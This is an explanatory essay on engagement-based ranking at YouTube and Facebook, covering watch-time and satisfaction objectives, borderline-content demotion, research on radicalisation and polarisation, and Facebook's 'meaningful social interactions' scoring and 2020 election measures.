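Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a yes-or-no event such as a click, meaning the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. Every time YouTube shows someone a video, it gains one training example. In the ordinary method each example counts once. Covington and colleagues instead gave each clicked video a weight equal to the time the person spent watching it, and left each ignored video with a weight of 1. If YouTube shows a video N times, k people click, and the i-th of them watches for Tᵢ seconds, the model learns

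odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

When few people click, N − k is close to N, so the odds are close to ΣTᵢ / N. That is the average number of seconds watched each time YouTube shows the video, counting the people who ignored it as zero. Two invented videos illustrate the difference this makes:

| | Times shown | Clicks | Average seconds watched per click | Odds the model learns | True seconds per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
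| Video A, misleading thumbnail | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 / 900 = 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Video B, plain thumbnail | 1,000 | 50 | 240 | 12,000 / 950 = 12.6 | 12.0 |

Video A gets twice as many clicks, so it would rank higher under the old system, but video B scores nearly four times as high under the new one. The method slightly overstates both scores, more so when clicks are common, but not enough to change the order here.

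The final ranking was generally a simple function of this expected watch time, and engineers kept adjusting it after A/B tests. The method deals well with the fault YouTube had identified in 2011, but in training it counts a minute of watching the same whether the viewer enjoyed it or barely paid attention.

### Asking viewers what they thought

YouTube's next fix was to survey viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time a viewer spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if she gives it four or five stars. A viewer who spends 40 minutes on a video she rates five stars and 80 minutes on one she rates two has two hours of watch time but only 40 minutes of valued watchtime.

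Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it receives and uses it to predict everyone else's. Engineers keep some answers out of the training data and check the predictions against them. This lets YouTube use the survey for ranking, but for people who didn't answer, it is again relying on a prediction from their behaviour.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Covington and colleagues published a paper that same year describing a system built around watch time. Both accounts can be true, since papers often describe systems that have been running for a while. But YouTube has never published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much satisfaction counted in 2016 or counts now.

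*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) gave the fullest public description of how YouTube combined measures of engagement and satisfaction. For each video, the model predicts both at once: engagement, such as whether a person will click and how long she will watch, and satisfaction, such as whether she will like the video or dismiss it. Training one network to make all these predictions is difficult because what helps it predict clicks may make it worse at predicting likes. The researchers therefore divided part of the network into "experts" that all the tasks share, and the network learns how much to use each expert for each task.

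The system then combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, whereas many platforms use a weighted sum. So one very low prediction drags down the whole score, however good the others are. Engineers set the weights by hand. In live tests, the version with eight experts raised an engagement measure by 0.45 per cent and a survey-based satisfaction measure by 3.07 per cent, compared with a simpler network. Both improved because prediction improved, so we can infer little from this result about what YouTube does when it has to give up one for the other. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) points out that the paper doesn't define the exact objective.

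Surveys were also flawed, because devoted viewers give high ratings to the channels they follow. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that five recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. A system that relied on viewers' opinions would rate the channel as excellent. Viewers can also sabotage a video's ratings, as they did in December 2018, when large numbers of them disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against the company's treatment of creators.

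Satisfaction measures what a video does for its viewer better than watch time does, but it can't show whether the video is false or harms someone else. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but he writes that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them.

### "Borderline" videos

By 2019 YouTube was also under pressure from advertisers. A boycott that began in March 2017 had led YouTube to remove ads from videos it considered questionable, and some channels lost millions of dollars. Bergen and Shaw reported that the company had introduced an internal measure called "quality watch time" but had not yet decided how to define quality.

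On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included miracle cures for serious illnesses and false claims about the 9/11 attacks. Fortune (2019) interpreted the announcement as a response to a BuzzFeed investigation, which had found YouTube still suggesting conspiracy videos and content from hate groups a year after promising to fix the problem. The change covered less than 1 per cent of the videos on the site, and applied at first to a small number of them in the United States. The videos stayed on YouTube, where people could still find them through search or by subscribing to the channels.

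The procedure follows the repair cycle. Up to nine outside evaluators assess a video using public guidelines, with doctors advising on medical claims, and YouTube trains models on their consensus to screen the rest. YouTube had already built classifiers in 2011 to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations, and had demoted tabloid material in 2015. A lack of tools therefore doesn't explain the delay in dealing with conspiracy theories, though misinformation is harder to define than nudity. YouTube did not apply the change in every country where it operates until March 2021.

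In June 2019 YouTube said that views of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than half in the United States. By December, according to its *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019), it had made more than 30 changes and watch time had fallen by 70 per cent. That figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only American viewing that came from recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to. It doesn't show whether viewers found the same videos another way.

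Nobody outside YouTube could check the 70 per cent figure. The company decided which videos were borderline, measured how long people watched them and published the percentage without the underlying numbers. At the time, it said it was "exploring options" for bringing in outside researchers.

The best independent test is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), by Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot (a former YouTube engineer) and Hany Farid. They collected more than 8 million "up next" recommendations over 15 months, starting from over 1,000 popular news and information channels without logging in, and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy videos. The share of recommendations that were for conspiracy videos fell steeply in the spring of 2019, which supports YouTube's claim that it had made a large change. The share then rose again, and by early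 2020 it was about 40 per cent below its level when YouTube announced its measures. The study counted recommendations while YouTube counted minutes watched, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but a single percentage from a good month would not have shown the rebound.

Goodrow, writing for YouTube, says that borderline videos are not good for business. Advertisers avoid them, many of the videos can't carry advertisements, and when the company demoted tabloid material, watch time over two and a half months was 0.5 per cent higher than when it was left alone. If this is right, YouTube had a financial reason to act sooner, so short-term profit does not fully explain the delay.

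He also argues that borderline content is no more engaging than other content on average, citing the low viewing figures of flat-earth videos. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a personalised system recommends videos to the people most likely to watch them, not to the average viewer. A video that bores nearly everyone can still keep a few people watching for hours.

### The radicalisation charge

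Critics blamed YouTube's pursuit of watch time for compulsive use and radicalisation. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about compulsive use. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the charge of radicalisation famous in a 2018 *New York Times* article, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", describing recommendations that grew steadily more extreme whatever subject she started with.

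*Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, published online in 2014 by Derek O'Callaghan and colleagues, had already documented part of this pattern. It examined the related videos that YouTube listed beside extreme-right videos in English and German. Someone watching one such video was likely to see more of the same, and could enter a narrow ideological bubble within a few clicks. The study started from extreme-right videos, so it doesn't show how many people reached them from elsewhere.

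In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined whether users moved towards more extreme channels. They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three groups: the "intellectual dark web", whose members discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ; the "alt-lite", which flirts with white nationalism; and the openly white nationalist "alt-right". They used more than 72 million comments to follow people from year to year. Many who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on videos from the milder groups, and the groups increasingly shared an audience.

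That is evidence that people moved, but not that the ranking caused it. The researchers also collected more than 2 million recommendations and simulated a viewer clicking through them. The simulated viewer could easily reach alt-lite videos from the intellectual dark web, but could reach the alt-right only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. However, this viewer had no watch history, which real recommendations depend on.

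Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic extremism* (2020). They categorised about 800 political channels and, again without logging in, estimated how recommendations sent traffic between them. They found that recommendations sent traffic away from radical channels and towards mainstream and cable news. Cobbe (2022), in *Regulating Recommending*, lists their article among the evidence that recommendation spreads far-right extremism, although Ledwich and Zaitsev say their data refute that claim.

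### What real viewers did

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used browsing records instead of simulated viewers in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021). The market research company Nielsen had recorded the web use of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, so most of the data come from before YouTube began demoting borderline videos.

These people mostly watched news from mainstream and largely centrist sources. The far-right audience was small, and its share of news viewers was stable. The researchers found no trend towards more extreme viewing as sessions went on, though such a trend would be expected if recommendations were drawing people towards the far right. Many people who watched far-right videos also read far-right sites elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they were already interested in such content when they came to YouTube.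 The audience for "anti-woke" channels grew steadily, but the researchers found no clear evidence that these channels led viewers to the far right.

The records cover desktop computers but not phones. They show which pages people opened but not which recommendations they declined, so the researchers had to infer how ranking affected those choices.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded their activity in 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. Only 6 per cent watched anything from an extremist channel, and 15 per cent watched something from an "alternative" channel, meaning one that can lead viewers to more extreme channels. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent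 on extremist channels.

These heavy viewers had mostly scored high on racial or gender resentment in a survey two years earlier. They tended to reach the videos by subscribing to the channels or following links from other sites. YouTube seldom recommended such videos to anyone who didn't subscribe, and people seldom clicked when it did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 2019 changes may be the reason. They don't clear YouTube of responsibility, because it still hosted the channels and recommended more of their videos to subscribers.

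Neither study tested whether recommendations change what people think. Naijia Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, published in 2025 as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site resembling YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and gave some people balanced recommendations and others recommendations slanted to one side. A further experiment imitated a rabbit hole, with videos that became progressively more extreme.

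Even heavy-handed slanting had little effect on people's views of the policies. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that algorithms polarise people. That seems fair for effects within a single sitting. But the experiments can't show what two years of slanted recommendations would do, and holding an opinion on the minimum wage is very different from holding white nationalist beliefs. The researchers also say that academic experiments of a feasible size can't detect very small effects.

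### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies simulate viewers and others track real ones. A program that clicks on every recommendation shows where the system could lead somebody, while browsing records show where people went. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Muhammad Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts with different political histories. Recommendations from extremist, conspiratorial and other problematic channels became more common as the accounts clicked further, especially for far-right accounts. Such recommendations never exceeded 2.5 per cent of the total, but over a third of the accounts received at least one. This is compatible with Chen's finding that real non-subscribers rarely followed such recommendations.

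Hosseinmardi and colleagues later combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They had automated accounts watch the same videos as real people had. Some accounts then continued with the person's actual choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than those that copied the person's choices, and the gap was largest for the most partisan viewers.

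The studies' dates don't fully explain why their findings differ. YouTube made its largest known change between 2016 and 2020, so a finding from 2020 can't rule out a problem with the system it ran in 2016. But Hosseinmardi's browsing records include three years from before the change and show no systematic pull to the far right, while Ribeiro's team collected its recommendations in 2019, after the change had begun. Controlled tests from the years of the billion-hours target would be much better evidence. YouTube ran such tests constantly, as platforms do, but Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that outside researchers have little access to the results.

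*Right-Wing YouTube* (2020), by Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, instead explains the growth of far-right video by supply and demand. YouTube made it cheap for anyone to broadcast and offered a share of the revenue, and there was an audience that mainstream outlets weren't serving. On this account, the far right could have grown under almost any ranking. Munger and Phillips found that its viewership peaked in 2017, well before YouTube demoted borderline videos. Ranking can still affect supply, because creators notice what gets recommended and make more of it. Studies that follow individual viewers from one video to the next would not detect that effect.

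The evidence counts heavily against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were radicalising ordinary viewers in large numbers, but it can't rule out serious harm to a few. If recommendations pushed one person in 100,000 into violent extremism, Hosseinmardi's panel of 300,000 would contain about three such people, too few for any statistical test to detect. Among the 2 billion monthly users that YouTube reported in 2019, there would be 20,000.

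### Whether the "Not interested" button works

YouTube lets people correct its recommendations by disliking a video, removing it from their watch history, or pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested these controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). In the study, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a single button for rejecting a video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four signals or, in a control group, no signal. The researchers then used more than half a billion recommendations to measure how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected.

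| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with sending nothing |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls don't block whole topics or points of view, and that blocking them could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but someone who presses "Not interested" on a video of a car crash probably wants to see fewer videos of car crashes.

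*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a much better result for the same button. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then tried different ways of removing it from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly removed 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, on average, but none of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video as it played. The button seems to work for users who, like these accounts, have a short, narrow viewing history and keep pressing it. Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing behind them, and few would have been so persistent.

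In a survey of 300 American adults for the 2023 study, 44 per cent had never heard of it. Those who had heard of it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, though such ratings are poor evidence that a control works. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls made users more satisfied, and other research in which people did not notice large effects from working controls.

### What YouTube says it optimises now

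Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction was the system's most important aim "after responsibility". YouTube's current help page for creators says the algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". YouTube's *Recommendations* page adds that the system considers a channel's reputation and quality. Watch time is no longer the main stated goal, but YouTube still lists it among its signals, alongside survey answers, likes and "Not interested" feedback.

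*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes one way YouTube pursues the long-term goal. Earlier systems combined the separate predictions using a formula that engineers had designed and whose settings were then tuned. Wu's team instead trained a model to combine them, treating the whole list of recommendations as one decision and optimising for long-term satisfaction. Training a model this way can improve one objective while worsening another, so the team also developed a method for keeping the trade-offs stable. They tested the system in live experiments, and YouTube deployed it.

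The system's inputs are still predictions of short-term behaviour, including the chance of a click and the watch time that follows. The system now combines them to raise a different quantity, which YouTube alone defines and measures. YouTube has not published whether "long-term" means a week or a year, or how much watch time it would give up for a better survey score.

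## Facebook: the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's most disputed change is better documented than YouTube's changes, which outsiders know about mostly from YouTube itself. This is because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave a large collection of internal documents to the press and American regulators in 2021. In the documents, staff argue about the weights in the ranking score, propose fixes, and note what managers accepted or refused.

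In January 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the site's main scrolling page of posts, to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

### A reform with two motives

Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and said the change would be good for the business in the long run.

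The documents give a second motive for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. People had also been writing fewer personal posts for years, despite Facebook's efforts to stop this. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, and although they never established the cause of the decline, they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of it.

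Facebook gave its staff two compatible motives for the change, one ethical and one commercial. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The commercial motive helps explain the form of the change. Facebook could have reduced passive viewing simply by showing less video, but it chose to reward the actions whose decline worried it.

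The change worked as a business measure. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

### How the points favoured arguments

Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with a points system and arranged the feed to earn as many points as it could. Hagey and Horwitz give the values:

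| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reports that Facebook had counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes since 2017. Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and so signalled a stronger feeling. Facebook also tended to put high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. A live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts.

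When half of a post's readers find it outrageous, its supporters comment to agree and its opponents comment to object, and the system awards 30 points for either kind of comment. Each objection invites a reply, so one argument can produce dozens of comments, while a popular holiday photograph collects likes and a few friendly remarks. The ranking models then predict more comments for similar posts, so the system shows them to more people. This can happen without anyone at Facebook intending to promote anger, as long as angry people comment more.

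In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook with the example of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or quarrelling about race. If every one of those counted as significant, the post earned 870,000 points before multipliers, the same as 870,000 likes.

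The angry reaction had a similar fault. Facebook would count it as five likes even if a user pressed it because she wished she had never seen the post. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the ranking would then show them more of it.

The angry button probably had less effect than its fame suggests. According to a 2020 document, users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". At five points each, that makes about 2 billion points a week for "angry" and 55 billion for "love". The libertarian Cato Institute used the same comparison to defend the weights, and argued that a rarely chosen emoji is a stronger sign of interest than a like. But site-wide totals don't show where angry reactions were concentrated. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that they were "much more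 frequent" on political misinformation, toxic posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine material, so the extra points could lift those posts even if they made little difference to the average feed. Comments and reshares, at up to 30 points, were probably still more important.

The score also included a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that other people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Facebook has not published the calculation, so this example uses invented numbers to show the logic. The columns for single actions give the probability that one user will take each action.

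| | Like | Reaction | Comment | Reshare | Points from this user | Downstream points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's wedding photo | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Accusation against a politician | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

Counting only this user's own predicted interactions, the wedding photo scores slightly higher. But if she reshares the accusation, her friends can be expected to leave four significant comments, worth 120 points. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that she will reshare it, which adds 0.60 points to its score. The political accusation therefore appears above her friend's wedding photo partly because other people might argue about it later.

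Facebook's usual remedy for a bad post was to cut its score, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still appear at the top of the feed. An employee raised the "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

### Publishers and parties change what they produce

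Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He said the posts that did well included junk science, disturbing news and gross images, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, since its traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's data scientists still took his complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

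Political parties gave Facebook similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Facebook heard comparable complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the site.

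These are the parties' own explanations, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has reason to blame somebody else. The Polish figure is one team's estimate. A research firm also found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers however Facebook ranked posts. Still, publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, which is the one the points system would create. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) also cites anecdotal reports from people who write politicians' online messages and say they need inflammatory language to compete.

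If the accounts are right, an A/B test would have missed this harm, because both groups of Polish users would have seen posts from the same party, which had made 80 per cent of its posts negative.

### What staff proposed and what managers decided

Facebook's researchers traced much of the trouble to reshares. According to one internal memo, misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He argued that such posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests on posts about health and civic affairs, reducing it cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change for those two subjects in the spring of 2020.

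The team wanted to go further. After a briefing with Zuckerberg, Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing a broader change, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition was hard to meet because MSI counted comments and reshares regardless of their content, so a fix that prevented quarrels and thoughtless sharing would tend to lower it. Staff had to justify their proposal using a metric they had come to distrust. Zuckerberg may have had good reason to worry, since the company had introduced MSI because it feared losing users, but his rule protected the proxy metric as well as the users.

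The angry reaction took longer to fix, and Merrill and Oremus found a different reason for the delay. By July 2019 staff were circulating a proposal to treat several reactions as no better than a like, or to ignore them. Its supporters said this would be easier than detecting toxic comments and would raise fewer policy concerns. At the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply the idea worldwide. A staff member wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out", since the company had avoided treating one emotion differently from another. Others had pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Staff raised the idea again later in 2019, but the weights did not change.

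| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The first cut in 2020 followed research showing that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. When the angry reaction's weight reached zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. The company had hesitated for more than a year over a fix that caused it no measurable loss. In the same round of changes, it stopped rewarding single-character comments, which had counted for 15 likes each and which people used to push posts up the feed.

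Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the reporting by saying, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but Facebook's own staff had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had responded. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and limit the damage.

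In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Zuckerberg had been unwilling to make a similar but broader change nearly a year and a half earlier. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents how news became less visible on Facebook over the following years.

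### Emergency measures around the 2020 election

Facebook had another set of ranking changes ready for emergencies, which it called "break glass" measures. It adopted 63 of them around the US presidential election of November 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that in the days after the vote, employees told Zuckerberg that false stories about discarded and miscounted ballots were going viral, and proposed an emergency change to the feed.

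Public accounts describe only 12 of the 63 measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post judged 80 per cent likely to break the rules would lose 80 per cent of its distribution. Executives at first resisted acting on low-confidence judgements because the software was often wrong, but ignoring those judgements would have meant missing most of the harmful posts. Facebook also demoted posts containing phrases associated with claims of voter fraud, and posts from publishers with poor scores for news quality.

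Facebook said in its own memo that it had taken the measures in response to "specific and unusual signals" and had spoken about them publicly. It withdrew many of them within weeks. It stopped demoting voter-fraud claims on 30 November, resumed after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and stopped again later that month. After the attack, it also capped the weight on live video at 60, down from as much as 600. A few measures lasted longer. As far as Jackson knows, Facebook has never reversed its decision to stop recommending groups less than 21 days old.

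Some employees say Facebook withdrew the safeguards to protect growth. Records support this for some of the changes to groups, which Facebook dropped after an internal study found that they reduced group growth too much for the harm they prevented. There is no public record of the reason for withdrawing most of the 63 safeguards.

The measures seem to have had a large effect while they lasted. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) followed posts that Americans had reshared at least 100 times between July 2020 and February 2021. Views of the misinformation among them fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the ranking changes from those of other moderation at the time.

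### The 2020 election experiments

While Facebook was changing its feed, a team of 17 outside researchers was running experiments on it with Meta's staff. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the team. Meta had no right to suppress the findings, but it helped choose the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, said the studies were conducted in a rigorous and trustworthy way, but that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

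From 24 September to 23 December 2020, an experiment gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first (Guess and colleagues, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Around 40,000 people on Facebook and Instagram volunteered, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

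People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both apps and liked, commented and reshared less. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the fall in time at 73 per cent, but this appears to be a misreading of the companion study, where the comparison group's daily use was 73 per cent higher than the average American user's. Some of the lost time went to competitors, with the primer reporting over 2 extra hours on TikTok and more than 5 on YouTube across the study. This shows that a company risks losing users' time to competitors if it gives up engagement ranking and they do not.

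The chronological feed also cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, that share rose because the chronological feed did not demote sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, as Facebook's usual ranking did. Posts from people and pages on the user's own political side fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed, and posts from the opposing side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Even so, users with the chronological feed and those with the usual feed did not differ detectably in their dislike of the other party, their views on issues or their turnout.

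A second experiment kept Facebook's ranking but removed every reshared post for three months. Facebook advertised the study to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 of them agreed to complete surveys and share their activity. Those who lost reshares used Facebook about 5 per cent less than the comparison group, according to the primer. They saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less on partisan news. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that they also knew less about current events and that their polarisation did not change measurably. This experiment is the closest test of the fix Facebook's staff wanted. The results support the staff on misinformation but also show a drawback they had not emphasised, because reshares carried real news as well.

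Other experiments in the project gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users, some of whom saw about a third fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. Their attitudes did not measurably change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a trial with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The attitudes of users who saw no political advertisements for six weeks did not measurably change either.

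The researchers also paid some people $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. The Facebook sample was 19,857 people and the Instagram sample 15,585. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. This effect was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Zuckerberg had justified the 2018 change on the grounds of well-being, but people who left Facebook felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations.

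### The dispute over the emergency measures

In a September 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study. They pointed out that Facebook had introduced its 63 emergency changes during the experiment, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The comparison group was using a feed that Facebook had temporarily cleaned up, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking also protects people from misinformation.

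In a separate set of Facebook data on links to more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent between election day and early March 2021. This period overlaps with the second half of the experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 against 100. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them. The ranked feed's share would then have been only 22 per cent lower than the chronological feed's, about half the gap the study found. This is only an illustration, because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently and their dates don't match. If false stories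 also surged after the election, as Bagchi and colleagues think possible, the measures may have had a larger effect than the 24 per cent suggests.

Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. Jackson reports that they said they had always described their findings as more complicated than Meta made them sound. In their original paper, they warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, which compared two feeds as they existed that autumn, but it doesn't justify the broader reading that Facebook's normal ranking reduces exposure to misinformation.

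The objection is weaker for the polarisation result. Cunningham (2023), an economist who analysed the experiments, notes that participants answered the attitude questions after about six weeks on average, close to election day. Measures that began after the vote had little time to affect those answers. But Facebook was also changing its ranking before the vote, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* lists changes to the feed algorithm on at least five dates between 29 September and 21 October 2020.

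Facebook had also begun to undo the 2018 reform before the experiment started. By 24 September 2020 it had limited downstream MSI for civic and health content, and that month it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. No one in the experiments saw the feed that Polish parties and Facebook's own data scientists had complained about in 2019, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether that feed did harm.

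### What three months can show

The experiments could detect effects on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.08 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. The null results therefore imply that changing one person's feed for some weeks did not shift their feelings by much more than a year of the national trend. This counts against the idea that Facebook's ranking quickly makes people hate their political opponents, but leaves room for an effect that builds up slowly.

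Guess and colleagues themselves suggested that three months might be too short. The treatment also changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends kept the ranked feed, so what those friends shared still depended on what the ranking had shown them, and parties and publishers kept writing for the users who still had it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, also notes that experiments on individual users miss any change in what people choose to produce. Removing a ranked feed doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of introducing one, either. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that turning the ranked feed on affected people's politics, while turning it off had little effect.

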